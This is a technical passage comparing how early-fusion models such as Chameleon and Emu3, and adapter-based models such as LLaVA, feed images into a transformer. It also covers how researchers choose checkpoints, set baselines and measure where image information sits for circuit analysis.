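# Early-fusion and adapter-based vision-language models as subjects for circuit analysis

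## How an image reaches the transformer in each design

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text, such as the answer to a question about a photograph. Some can also produce images. Nearly all of them do most of their processing with a transformer, the kind of network used in text-only language models such as Llama and GPT. A transformer operates on a sequence of vectors, so the designers of a vision-language model must choose how to convert a grid of pixels into such a sequence.

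Two ways of passing an image to a transformer date from 2023 and 2024. An early-fusion model, in the narrow sense, turns the image into discrete codes that share one vocabulary with text, and its developers train a single transformer on both from the start. Some researchers use the term more loosely. The usual examples are Chameleon, from Meta, and Emu3, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. An adapter-based model passes the output of a separate vision encoder through a small trained network, the projector, into a language model that was already trained on text alone. LLaVA is the best-known case. Newer systems have overtaken all three models, and some mix the two designs, but the original three have public weights and simple structures. This makes them convenient subjects for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's outputs by the computations inside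 it.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A text-only transformer starts from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. An embedding table holds one row for each token in the vocabulary. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Chameleon, each row has 4,096 numbers, according to the table of models in *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024). Looking up the rows for a sentence gives one vector per token, and each token's place in the sequence is called its position.

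The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in this model. Within a layer, attention moves information between positions, and a small network called an MLP then transforms each position's vector on its own. Neither overwrites what was there. If $x_i^l$ is the vector at position $i$ on entry to layer $l$, then

$$x_i^{l+1} = x_i^l + a_i^l + m_i^l$$

where $a_i^l$ is the attention output and $m_i^l$ the MLP output. This running sum is the residual stream at position $i$. Since it is a sum, a researcher can take it apart again and ask how much a given component put in. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the vector into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and a normalising step turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

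Attention consists of several heads working in parallel. In each head, position $i$ assigns a weight $A_{ij}$ to every position $j$ that it can attend to. The weights sum to one, and the head adds to position $i$ a weighted average of linearly transformed vectors from those positions. A causal mask sets $A_{ij}$ to zero whenever $j$ comes after $i$, so each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. If the picture comes before the question, nothing at the image positions (the places in the sequence that hold parts of the picture) can depend on the question. Image information reaches the answer only when some later position attends to the image positions.

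### What finding a circuit involves

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that accounts for its behaviour on a task. Suppose the prompt is a photograph of a cheetah followed by "This animal is a", and the model continues with "cheetah". Finding the circuit means identifying which attention heads and MLPs produced that word from the photograph, and at which positions they acted.

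Researchers rely on interventions for circuit analysis. Attention knockout sets chosen attention weights to zero so that some positions cannot attend to others. Activation patching replaces an internal activation with its value from a run on another input and measures the change in output. In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) use patching to test whether a component belongs to a circuit. They run a model on an original image and an altered one, copy one component's activation from the original run into the altered run, and count the component as part of the circuit if the original behaviour returns. A finer version scores the connections between components and removes the weakest as long as task performance holds, which leaves a sparse graph.

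A circuit is always defined for a particular task, measure of success and set of inputs. A head that passes the patching test on questions about colour may have no effect on counting. The graph also starts at a different point in each of the two designs.

### An image as code numbers: Chameleon and Emu3

Chameleon uses a separate network, the image tokenizer, to convert an image before it reaches the transformer. The tokenizer replaces each patch of the image with the nearest entry in a fixed list of vectors, the codebook. It is a modified VQ-GAN, a type of network trained to rebuild a picture from its codes. Chan, Corona and colleagues (2024) report in *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens* that the tokenizer's training put extra weight on faces and other salient regions, and that Meta doubled the share of pictures with faces.

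Take one photograph at 512 × 512 pixels. The tokenizer reduces it to a 32 × 32 grid of vectors, one for each patch of 16 × 16 pixels. For each vector $z$ it finds the nearest of the 8,192 codebook entries,

$$k = \arg\min_j \lVert z - e_j \rVert$$

and keeps only the number $k$. The photograph is now 1,024 whole numbers, in rows from top to bottom like text on a page. The sizes come from Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *MoMa*, a follow-up from Meta that takes Chameleon as its base.

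The transformer treats these image codes as ordinary vocabulary entries. Chameleon's vocabulary has 65,536 entries, 8,192 of which are image codes, and code $k$ selects a row of the same embedding table that is used for words. The transformer receives this learned row instead of the codebook vector $e_k$, which has 256 numbers, and the row need not resemble $e_k$. A special end-of-image token, written [EOI], directly follows the 1,024 image positions and carries information beyond marking where the image ends.

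Chameleon's developers trained the transformer to predict the next token. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Serra and colleagues note that Chameleon's loss covers image codes as well as text. At each image position, the model must therefore make available any information it may need for later text and also predict the code of the next patch, which depends largely on colour and texture. Predicting image codes is also how Chameleon produces pictures. It generates 1,024 codes, and a decoder turns them into pixels.

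*Emu3* (2024) describes the same path with finer patches. Its tokenizer turns a 512 × 512 image into 4,096 codes, one for every 8 × 8 pixels, from a codebook of 32,768. The transformer follows Llama-2, with a larger embedding layer to fit the codes. Special tokens mark where the image begins and ends and where each row of codes ends, and the image's resolution precedes the codes as plain text. Image codes far outnumber the words of a caption and would dominate the loss, so the developers gave them a weight of 0.5. They also placed some captions before the image and some after it, so that the model learns both to generate images from descriptions and to describe images. In a later stage aimed at questions about images, they dropped the loss on image codes, so Emu3 learns to predict images in pretraining but not in every training stage of every released version.

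### An image as projected vectors: LLaVA

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes LLaVA, which joins two existing networks, the vision encoder CLIP and the language model Vicuna, through a trained connection. LLaVA has no codebook. CLIP's encoder, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions, is a vision transformer. It cuts the image into patches, converts each patch to a vector, and passes the vectors through attention layers without a causal mask, so every patch can attend to every other.

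In LLaVA-1.5, the widely used second version, the image measures 336 × 336 pixels and the encoder returns a 24 × 24 grid, or 576 patch vectors, as *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) sets out. Each vector has 1,024 numbers. The projector maps it to 5,120 numbers, the width of the language model's own embeddings in the configuration that *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes. In the original LLaVA the projector was a single matrix,

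$$H_v = W Z_v$$

with $Z_v$ the encoder's patch vectors and $H_v$ the result. LLaVA-1.5 uses a two-layer MLP. Projectors of this sort treat each patch vector independently, a point that Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, build into their formal description of the design. Whatever exchange between patches took place before the language model took place in the encoder.

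The projected vectors are then placed in the sequence with the text embeddings, and the language model's layers process both in the same way. These vectors don't correspond to discrete codes or vocabulary entries, although many papers call them "visual tokens" and Liu and colleagues compare training the projector to training a visual tokenizer.

Training had two stages. In the first, on 595,000 pairs of images and captions, only the projector changed, while encoder and language model stayed frozen. In the second, on 158,000 examples of questions and instructions with answers, the projector and the language model changed together. The encoder stayed frozen throughout. The loss in both stages came from the answer text alone, through the probability

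$$p(X_a \mid X_v, X_{\text{instruct}}) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid X_v, X_{\text{instruct},<i}, X_{a,<i})$$

where $X_v$ is the image, $X_{\text{instruct}}$ the question and $X_a$ the answer. No term asks for a prediction at an image position. The language model's training shaped what happens there only through its usefulness to text further along.

LLaVA's training data randomly places the question before or after the image in the first turn of a conversation. Image positions can attend to the question only when it comes first, so an experiment whose prompts mix the two orders combines two different computations.

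### How many bytes of the image get in

Chameleon's transformer receives each image as 1,024 codes, each chosen from 8,192 options. A code carries at most $\log_2 8192 = 13$ bits, so the whole image carries at most 13,312 bits, or 1,664 bytes. The same image stored as raw pixels, with one byte for each of three colours, takes 786,432 bytes. Two photographs with the same codes and the same accompanying text produce identical activations in every layer, even if they look different.

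An image's codes carry less information than this limit because some codes are more common than others and neighbouring codes are related. Chan and colleagues measured an entropy of 11.27 bits per code in the first 500,000 Chameleon codes from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, which lowers the figure to about 1,443 bytes. Their calculation uses only how often each code occurs, so any regularity between neighbours, such as adjacent patches of sky, would lower the true amount further. Emu3 has a higher limit of 7,680 bytes, from 4,096 codes at 15 bits each.

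LLaVA-1.5 has no comparable ceiling on how much image information reaches the transformer. Its encoder outputs 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers, which at 16 bits per number would fill about 1.18 million bytes, more than three times the size of the 336 × 336 image. The vectors cannot contain more information about the image than the pixels did, and they can still lose details, because training on captions did little to make the encoder keep what captions leave out. This loss results from how the encoder was trained, and one cannot compute it by counting codes.

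| | Chameleon | Emu3 | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image size in pixels | 512 × 512 | about 512 × 512 | 336 × 336 |
| Pixels per patch | 16 × 16 | 8 × 8 | 14 × 14 |
| Image positions | 1,024 | 4,096 | 576 |
| Starting vector at each | one of 8,192 rows | one of 32,768 rows | continuous |
| Ceiling from the code format | 1,664 bytes | 7,680 bytes | none |
| Loss on the image in pretraining | yes | yes, at half weight | no |

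### Local codes and mixed vectors

A Chameleon code describes mostly the look of its own patch. The tokenizer is trained to reconstruct images faithfully, which doesn't require a code for "dog". Chan and colleagues tested how much single codes reveal about objects, using photographs labeled with whole objects, their parts and their sub-parts. Knowing one Chameleon code reduced uncertainty about the whole object by about 1.6% and about the part by 0.3%. Chan and colleagues conclude that codes correspond best to parts, based on a different measure, how accurately a label can be guessed from a code. Accuracy was 4.4% for parts and 2.5% for wholes, so the preference is slight. The labels apply to the entire image rather than to the patch, which probably makes the codes look less informative than they are, but even allowing for that, a single code is a poor guide to what the picture shows.

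By the time a LLaVA patch vector leaves CLIP, it has passed through many rounds of attention over the entire picture, so the vector from a dog's ear may already hold information about the dog, the lawn and the second dog behind it. If a researcher finds the concept "dog" at that position in an early layer of the language model, the finding is ambiguous in LLaVA because the encoder may have supplied the concept, whereas in Chameleon the transformer must have assembled most of it from codes.

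Chameleon's transformer processes the image patches in order under a causal mask, so the position for the top left corner can never receive information from the patches below it, in any layer. Only the last image position and those after it can attend to the whole image, which is one possible reason for such a model to gather a summary just after the image. LLaVA's patch vectors come from CLIP's image encoder, which has no causal mask, so even the first vector can carry information about the bottom right corner.

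### Finite and continuous starting points

Chameleon uses rotary embeddings (*Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference*, 2024), which encode position by rotating vectors inside the attention computation and add nothing to the starting vector. The residual stream at an image position therefore enters the first layer as one of 8,192 vectors, and the same set is used for every image. A researcher can list them all, or swap one code for another and be sure that the new vector occurred in training.

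Unlike Chameleon, LLaVA does not draw its image inputs from a fixed list of codes. It represents an image as 576 vectors, and a slight change of lighting can alter all of them. If an experimenter replaces one vector with zeros, the language model receives an input that the encoder may never produce, so a strange answer could result from either the unusual input or the missing information. Using a vector from another real image instead helps only partly, because the neighbouring vectors already contain some of the information in the one removed. Removing a code in Chameleon before the first layer comes much closer to removing all the information about a patch.

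LLaVA is easier than Chameleon to study with the many attribution methods that use gradients, which measure how a small change at one point alters the output. In LLaVA, gradients can be computed from the answer back through the projector and encoder to individual pixels. In Chameleon, they stop at the code, because the choice of the nearest codebook entry changes abruptly and has no useful gradient.

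### Descendants of the two designs

Discrete image codes remain in use. *Emu3.5* (2025) presents a tokenizer with a vocabulary of 131,072 codes that needs only a quarter as many codes per image as Emu3 did. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes an open multimodal model, uses this tokenizer at one code per 16 × 16 pixels. At 17 bits per code, a 512 × 512 image takes at most 2,176 bytes, not far above Chameleon's figure. It is uncertain whether these newer codes are as local as the old ones. *Apertus 1.5* says the tokenizer was trained only to reconstruct pixels, but *Emu3.5* reports that it was also trained to match features from SigLIP, an encoder that, like CLIP, learned from captioned images. Unless the released tokenizer differs from the one described in *Emu3.5*, that paper's account is more reliable because it comes from the tokenizer's developers, and the codes can't be assumed to represent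 only appearance.

The adapter-based InternVL3.5 takes 448 × 448 pixels and merges each 2 × 2 block of encoder vectors into one, which leaves 256 image positions, each covering four patches. Lee and colleagues applied the basic adapter design at a much larger scale, training a projector of about 50 million parameters between a frozen 400-million-parameter encoder and a frozen 743-billion-parameter language model, GLM-5.2. They also observe that most current vision-language models are made by training the encoder and language model together on multimodal data. LLaVA used CLIP's encoder, which had been trained separately on captions. Joint training changes the encoder, so a researcher cannot assume that its patch vectors contain the same information as CLIP's.

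## Choosing models to compare and recording how they were built

To compare the two designs, a researcher has to choose particular checkpoints (saved sets of a model's weights). Searching the literature for "early fusion" is a poor way to find them because authors use the phrase for different things.

### What "early fusion" means in different papers

Dong and Crisan (2025), in *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models*, study how models answer questions about charts. They call a model early-fusion if it joins the output of its vision component to the text tokens in one sequence, which the language model processes with ordinary self-attention. They contrast this with deep fusion, where cross-attention brings image information into the language model's layers without putting it in the sequence. By this definition, LLaVA and all the other models discussed below are early-fusion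 models.

Chameleon's developers use "early fusion" more narrowly. Their abstract, quoted on Hugging Face's *Chameleon* documentation page, calls the models "early-fusion token-based". In *Beyond Accuracy*, Wang, Zekas and colleagues (2026) use the phrase the same way, for a transformer that handles text and images in one space of discrete tokens. Serra and colleagues instead describe fusing the two kinds of representation early in training, so "early" refers to a time in training rather than a place in the network. LLaVA fuses early by Dong and Crisan's standard but late by Serra and colleagues' standard, because its language model had finished its text training before it received any images.

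"Native multimodal" has the same problem. Serra and colleagues reserve it for models that were trained from scratch on images and text, use no text-aligned encoder such as CLIP, and can generate images. The wider definition requires only training on both from the start. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids both labels and sorts its models into groups, but it defines the groups by different criteria. It classes Chameleon by its shared vocabulary and Liquid by its origin as a text-only language model, although Liquid also has image codes in its vocabulary.

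### Four properties to record

Recording four facts about each model is safer than labeling it early-fusion or adapter-based. These are the format in which an image enters the transformer, the kind of encoder that produces that input, the transformer's training history, and what the model can output.

The format is either discrete codes or continuous vectors. Some models, such as DeepSeek's Janus, use one format for images they receive and another for images they generate, so the entry should describe the path under study. Serra and colleagues list Janus's encoder as SigLIP in their text but as a vector quantizer in their table of models. Zhang and colleagues' description of its successor, Janus-Pro, explains the discrepancy. Photographs enter as continuous SigLIP vectors, and a separate path uses discrete codes to generate images. A circuit that runs from a photograph to a word therefore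 starts from the SigLIP vectors.

The important fact to record about an encoder is its training objective, which may have been to rebuild images or to match them with text. A model may also have no encoder and take in raw patches through a single matrix, though none of the models below does. The two objectives produce different kinds of vectors. *Twins* (Gong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared features from SigLIP, which is trained to match images with text, with those from a VAE, a network that compresses and rebuilds images. SigLIP discards much of the fine detail that a VAE needs. A SigLIP vector had 768 numbers and a VAE vector 128, but within a single class of image the SigLIP vectors varied along only about 15 independent directions, against about 35 for the VAE.

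A model's image-token format and its image encoder are separate properties. VILA-U uses discrete image codes, as Chameleon does, but its tokenizer builds them on SigLIP features. A researcher who assumed that all discrete codes describe local appearance would misinterpret VILA-U's image representations from the first layer onward.

The record should include whether each model was trained from scratch or started from a text-only parent model. Emu3 uses Llama-2's layout but none of its weights, so a similar architecture is not evidence of a parent. If there is a parent, the record should also include whether later training changed its weights. LLaVA's developers fine-tuned the language model, whereas Lee and colleagues kept GLM-5.2 frozen.

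Whether a model outputs images is the property most likely to mislead if recorded as a simple yes or no. According to Serra and colleagues, the training loss covers both image and text tokens in Chameleon, Emu3, Janus and VILA-U, but only text in LLaVA-OneVision and Pixtral. In Janus, though, a photograph that enters through SigLIP has no codes for the model to predict, so the image loss probably acts on different positions from those a researcher would study. Janus-Pro generates images by predicting codes one after another, while ByteDance's BAGEL uses diffusion, which turns noise into a picture over many steps. On Wang and colleagues' benchmark, which runs from 0 to 1, BAGEL scored 0.73 for generating images and Janus-Pro scored 0.50, while their scores for understanding images were closer, at 0.72 and 0.68.

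| Model | Format of input image | Encoder | Text-only parent | Output | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B and 34B | discrete | reconstruction (VQ-GAN) | none | text; image generation withheld | gated, safety-tuned |
| Emu3 | discrete | reconstruction (VQ-GAN) | none | text and images | Emu3-Gen, Emu3-Chat |
| Liquid | discrete | reconstruction (Chameleon's VQ-GAN) | Gemma 7B | text and images | Liquid-V1-7B |
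| VILA-U | discrete | text-aligned (SigLIP), then quantized | LLaMA-2-7B | text and images | VILA-U-7B |
| Janus | continuous | text-aligned (SigLIP) | DeepSeek-LLM-1.3B | text and images | Janus-1.3B |
| BAGEL | continuous | text-aligned (SigLIP) | Qwen2.5-7B | text and images | BAGEL-7B-MoT |
| LLaVA-OneVision | continuous | text-aligned (SigLIP) | Qwen2-7B | text | LLaVA-OneVision-7B |
| Pixtral | continuous | its own (Pixtral-ViT) | Mistral Nemo 12B | text | Pixtral-12B |
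| Qwen3-VL | continuous | text-aligned (SigLIP 2) | Qwen3 | text | several, 2B to 235B |
| Gemma 3 | continuous | text-aligned (SigLIP) | none | text | pretrained and instruction-tuned |

Chameleon and LLaVA-OneVision, the obvious pair, differ in all four properties, so any of these could explain a difference between their circuits. The table contains closer pairs. Liquid uses Chameleon's image tokenizer at the same 512 × 512 resolution, and its developers also trained it to produce images. It differs from Chameleon mainly in that it began as a text-only model. Liquid and VILA-U have the same format and similar histories and outputs, but different encoders. Data and training length also vary within these closer pairs, but a difference between their circuits has fewer possible explanations.

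Gemma 3 and Emu3 both learned from images and text from the start, but otherwise they were built differently. Calling a newer model "natively multimodal" therefore establishes only that it trained on both from the start. Apertus 1.5, an open model from 2026, uses Emu3.5's tokenizer. We can determine its image format from the tokenizer, but not whether its transformer began from the weights of an earlier, text-only Apertus.

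Comparing layers by relative depth instead of layer number avoids mismatches between any two models with different numbers of layers. Janus has 24 layers and Chameleon-34B has 48, so layer 20 is near the end of Janus but before the middle of Chameleon-34B.

### What Meta released of Chameleon

Meta released Chameleon's weights in June 2024 under a research-only licence (Meta, *Releasing New AI Research Models to Accelerate Innovation at Scale*, 2024). Researchers must accept the licence and supply personal details before downloading the weights. The released model differs from the one Meta trained in two ways that affect circuit analysis.

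The released Chameleon models produce only text, because Meta withheld the image generation model, citing remaining risks. Their weights still come from training that included image prediction, so they remain good subjects for studying the effects of that training, but experimenters cannot use them to study image generation itself. Others have since restored that ability by fine-tuning. One such model, Anole, generates alternating text and images, and the Hugging Face user leloy distributes a converted copy. Anole's weights differ from Chameleon's, so a circuit found in one model needs to be tested again in the other.

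Meta also tuned the released models for safety and did not publish the base checkpoints, the weights from before that tuning. Hugging Face warns that the model may refuse open questions and recommends more concrete ones. This affected the main comparative study, in which Chameleon-7B completed the prompt "This animal is a" after a photograph but Chameleon-34B refused. For their activation-patching experiment, Serra and colleagues therefore gave the larger model an extra instruction to answer with a single word, number or short phrase. A difference between the two models in that experiment could reflect the instruction as well as model size.

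The larger model also has two names. Meta announced it as 34B, but titled its Hugging Face repository "Meta Chameleon 30B", and the model card for the smaller version lists checkpoints with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. Serra and colleagues report on "Chameleon-34B" and cite the 30b repository, while Zhang and colleagues report on "Chameleon-30B". These are the same weights, so collecting results on Chameleon requires searching for both names.

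Hugging Face's first code example for Chameleon places the image after the question, so the image positions can attend to the question, unlike in Serra and colleagues' prompts. Chameleon's context holds only 4,096 tokens, so three images fill three quarters of it and a fourth leaves no room for text. The configuration includes an option to arrange the normalisation steps differently, which is off in the default settings that match the 7B model. It is worth comparing the configuration files of both model sizes before reusing code that decomposes the residual stream.

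The hardware requirements are modest. Zhang and colleagues needed about 14 to 16 gigabytes of GPU memory for a 7-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision, and Serra and colleagues ran Chameleon-34B on two 40-gigabyte GPUs.

### Which Emu3, and which LLaVA

*Emu3* describes two checkpoints made by training the pretrained model further. Emu3-Gen, for image generation, was trained with a loss on image codes alone and at a resolution raised from 512 to 720 pixels. Emu3-Chat, for questions about images, was trained with a loss on text alone. In both cases, the further training dropped part of the objective that makes the model comparable to Chameleon.

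Serra and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Emu3-Gen themselves using LoRA, which trains small additions to the weight matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. They made one pass over 37,500 examples from VQAv2 (questions about photographs) and MS-COCO (captions), plus 150,000 from LLaVA's instruction data. This was a reasonable fix, but it means they studied a model that BAAI never released. The model was also trained on the training portions of two datasets that the study later used for testing, which probably raised its scores there. Zhang and colleagues used Emu3-Chat, so the difference in weights is one possible reason for any disagreement between the two papers about "Emu3".

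Image size may also differ from the model's standard setting. Serra and colleagues mention 1,024 image tokens in Emu3. At one token for every 8 × 8 pixels, that would correspond to a 256 × 256 picture, while a 512 × 512 picture would need 4,096. A record of an experiment should therefore give the number of image positions actually used.

Models called LLaVA vary even more. The "LLaVA" in Serra and colleagues' figures is LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which uses SigLIP and Qwen2-7B where the original LLaVA used CLIP and Vicuna. The right parent model for a before-and-after comparison depends on which LLaVA a paper used.

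For some models the candidate parent is only an approximation. Zhang and colleagues used LLaMA-7B as a text-only control for Chameleon-7B. The two have similar architectures, but Chameleon was not built from LLaMA's weights, so any difference between them includes the effects of two separate training runs. Qwen3-VL does descend from Qwen3, but Qwen3's developers have not fully disclosed its pretraining data, and Zhang and colleagues regard the older Qwen2.5-7B, whose pretraining is documented as text-only, as the cleaner control.

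### Baselines

The models differ widely in skill even before ablation, which removes part of a model's computation. In Serra and colleagues' tests on VQAv2, where 1 is a perfect score, Chameleon-7B and Janus scored 0.51, Emu3 0.57, Chameleon-34B 0.59, VILA-U 0.71, Pixtral 0.79 and LLaVA-OneVision 0.80. If an ablation lowers two models' scores by 0.2 each, the weaker model loses a larger share of its original score.

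Dividing by each model's own baseline corrects for this only if a model with no access to the image would score zero. On VQAv2 it would not, because many questions have a likely answer that requires no picture. A better measure uses the score without an image as the floor:

$$r = \frac{s_{\text{ablated}} - s_{\text{no image}}}{s_{\text{intact}} - s_{\text{no image}}}$$

Here $r$ is the share of the image's contribution that survives the ablation. One of Serra and colleagues' ablations lowered Chameleon-7B's score from 0.51 to 0.25. If the model would score zero without the image, about half of the contribution survived. If it would score 0.20, only 16% survived. Serra and colleagues do not report a no-image baseline, so we cannot tell from their published numbers which estimate is right.

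Measuring the floor takes one extra run per model. The simplest way is to leave the image out, but this also removes the end-of-image token and shortens the sequence. Substituting an unrelated photograph keeps the format intact but may steer the model towards a wrong answer. Running both versions gives a range for the floor.

Scores far below the floor are also a warning. When Serra and colleagues blocked text positions from attending to image positions, VILA-U still scored 0.39 on VQAv2 and Pixtral 0.37, but Janus and LLaVA-OneVision fell to 0.00. A model that had only lost access to the image would still guess some answers correctly, so a score of zero suggests broader damage that stopped the model from giving usable answers.

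The same check applies to tasks without images. Zhang and colleagues tested Emu3-Chat on text-only navigation puzzles with two possible answers, where guessing gets about half right. The intact model scored 41.6%, and one intervention reduced this to 0%. Because the starting score was already below chance, we cannot treat the drop as a measure of lost spatial ability until someone has counted how many answers were valid.

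## Measuring where image information sits

After choosing a model and recording its baseline scores, a researcher needs to know which positions hold information about the image, and in which layers. Serra and colleagues compared the directions of image and text vectors, measured how much attention text positions give to each image position, and checked whether the vectors at a position cluster by what the photographs show. In several cases, these measurements identify different positions.

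### The gap between image and text vectors

The cosine similarity of two vectors compares their directions and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Chameleon-7B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large almost always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero. Unrelated vectors would therefore give a value near zero.

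Serra and colleagues ran 10,000 captioned photographs from the Flickr30k collection through each model and computed the median cosine similarity between image and text vectors at each layer. In both sizes of Chameleon, it stayed under 0.10 at every layer. Emu3 and LLaVA-OneVision both started at about 0.2, but Emu3 fell to 0 in the last layers while LLaVA-OneVision rose to 0.5. The similarity also rose in Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U. VILA-U takes in images as discrete codes, so discrete codes alone are not enough to keep image and text vectors apart.

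Some prompts in this test put the captions before the image, and others put them after it. When the captions come first, image positions can attend to them, which should make image and text vectors more alike if it has any effect, so the mixed order is unlikely to explain Chameleon's low figures.

Because cosine ignores length, Serra and colleagues also grouped the vectors with a clustering algorithm, Advanced Density Peaks, which looks for regions where vectors lie close together. The algorithm receives no information about which vectors came from images. They then computed a homogeneity score, a measure that Rosenberg and Hirschberg introduced in 2007:

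$$h = 1 - \frac{H(M \mid K)}{H(M)}$$

Here $M$ is the modality of a vector (image or text), $K$ is its cluster, and $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty in bits. If every cluster contains only one modality, $h$ is 1. Chameleon and Emu3 scored 1 in every layer, while LLaVA-OneVision fell from almost 1 to about 0.6 in its later layers. The analysis dropped clusters with fewer than 50 vectors, so a small mixed group would not affect the score.

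Clusters with a homogeneity of 0.6 can still consist mostly of one modality. With equal numbers of image and text vectors, $H(M)$ is one bit, so a score of 0.6 leaves 0.4 bits of uncertainty about a vector's modality once its cluster is known. If all clusters were equally mixed, each would be about 92% one modality. Image and text vectors in LLaVA-OneVision move closer together with depth, but most of them remain easy to tell apart.

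The size of the gap between image and text vectors does not show where image information is. The vectors can be at right angles to each other and still both encode "cheetah", each in its own set of directions. An attention head can map one set of directions to the other, because it applies a learned linear transformation to its input.

### How text positions divide their attention

To see which image positions the text attends to, Serra and colleagues added up the attention weights that each position $j$ receives in layer $l$ from the text after the image, across all heads. Call this total $a_j^l$. The position's share is then

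$$f_j^l = \frac{a_j^l}{\sum_{m \le N} a_m^l}$$

where $N$ is the position of [EOI]. The shares of all positions up to and including $N$ add up to one.

Because of that division, the shares measure how text positions distribute their attention within the image part of the prompt, not how much attention they give it in total. In a layer where text positions attend almost entirely to one another, a single image position can still have a share of 80%.

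The test used 100 ImageNet photographs of each of 100 kinds of animal, with each photograph followed by the text "This animal is a". In Chameleon and Emu3, a few positions received much of the attention. In LLaVA-OneVision, the end-of-image token [EOI] received at most a fifth of the attention, and the ordinary image positions received the rest.

A large share of attention does not guarantee that much information moves. If the transformed vector from position $j$ is very short, or nearly the same for every photograph, even a weight of 0.8 conveys little about this one. A head's weights must also sum to one, so they have to go somewhere even when no position holds useful information. Trained transformers often put most of the weight on a few fixed positions, called attention sinks, and Lee and colleagues note that the first positions of a sequence tend to become sinks.

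### Whether a position encodes what the image shows

Neighbourhood overlap tests content directly. Take the vector at one position, say [EOI], for each of $n$ photographs. For photograph $i$, find the $k$ other photographs whose vectors at that position are closest to its own, and call this set $Q_i^l$. Then compare it with a reference set $G_i$ of photographs that really are similar:

$$\chi^l = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|Q_i^l \cap G_i|}{k}$$

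For ImageNet, Serra and colleagues use all photographs of the same class as the reference set and set $k$ to 30. The overlap is then the average fraction of a photograph's 30 nearest neighbours that show the same kind of animal. With 100 equally sized classes, the overlap expected by chance is about 0.01. An overlap of 0.4 means that, on average, 12 of the 30 neighbours match.

| Model and position | Share of text-to-image attention | Overlap with classes |
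|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B, [EOI] | 40–50% in layers 2–6, above 15–20% in the second half | above 0.4 |
| Chameleon-7B, last image position | 66–86% in middle and final layers | near 0 |
| Chameleon-7B, 32nd image position | high in layers 5–10 | near 0 |
| Emu3, [EOI] | above 30–40% after layer 10 | above 0.25 |
| Emu3, positions giving the image size | 10–40% before layer 17 and after layer 30 | near 0 |
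| LLaVA-OneVision, [EOI] | 10–20% up to layer 13, then under 10% | about 0.2, falling below 0.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, ordinary image positions | nearly all the rest | above 0.4 |

Attention can mislead about where Chameleon-7B holds image information. The last image position has close to zero overlap with the classes, even though it receives between two thirds and six sevenths of the attention in the middle and late layers and is the only image position that can attend to the whole picture. [EOI] encodes the animal far better, but a researcher who relied on attention alone would study the last image position instead, because [EOI] receives a much smaller share in the same layers.

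In Emu3, a cleaner case, the positions that encode the image's size come before the image codes, so under a causal mask they cannot contain anything about the picture except its size. Yet up to 40% of the attention from text positions to the image goes to these size positions.

Overlap also has weaknesses. When Serra and colleagues blocked text positions from attending to Chameleon-7B's last image position, its captioning score on MS-COCO fell from 0.48 to 0.32. They write that no special position other than [EOI] plays a significant role, but losing a third of the score seems significant. The position may hold information that nearest neighbours would miss because it lies in directions that contribute little to the distances between vectors. Alternatively, blocking a position that normally receives most of a head's attention may disrupt the head regardless of what the position contains.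 Chameleon-34B lost only 0.01 in the same test, so the effect may be specific to the smaller model.

Janus has the opposite mismatch, since its [EOI] token encodes the class from the earliest layers but blocking it barely changes the scores. A high overlap shows that information is present at a position, but testing whether the answer depends on that information requires an intervention.

The measure is also harder to interpret at ordinary image positions, because it compares the same position across different photographs. In Chameleon, position 100 holds a patch near the top left corner, which may show part of an ear in one photograph and sky in the next. Serra and colleagues average the overlap over positions, so a model could spread a full description of the animal across many positions and still score low. LLaVA-OneVision has an advantage on this measure because its encoder has already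 mixed information across patches, so every position can carry the class when it enters the language model. The high, steady overlap at its image positions is consistent with the encoder having supplied most of that class information.

In Chameleon-7B and Emu3, the ordinary image positions gain some class information in the early layers and gradually lose it after layer 10. Patch layout cannot explain this loss, because the photographs and their patches are the same in every layer, so the loss reflects a change inside the model. In Chameleon-34B, the overlap at [EOI] passes 0.4 after layer 16 of 48, while the other positions stay below 0.25.

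Animal classes are a narrow test of what a picture shows, so Serra and colleagues repeated the measurement on MS-COCO, using the captions as the reference. They turned each caption into a vector with a text encoder and counted two photographs as similar if their captions' vectors were close. The curves closely resembled those for ImageNet. [EOI] scored higher than the ordinary image positions in Chameleon and Emu3, but lower in LLaVA-OneVision.

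### The cosine between average vectors

Lee and colleagues measured the gap between image and text vectors in GLM-5.2, the frozen 743-billion-parameter model with a trained projector. At each layer they averaged each set of vectors and took the cosine between the two averages. The cosine started at 0.02, rose to 0.46 by layer 12, and reached 0.91 at layer 77, the last.

These numbers look far higher than LLaVA-OneVision's 0.5, but they are a different statistic. Suppose we scale every vector to length one, as Lee and colleagues did, and call the average image vector $\bar{u}$ and the average text vector $\bar{v}$. The average cosine over all pairs of one image vector and one text vector is then

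$$\bar{u} \cdot \bar{v} = \lVert \bar{u} \rVert \, \lVert \bar{v} \rVert \, \cos(\bar{u}, \bar{v})$$

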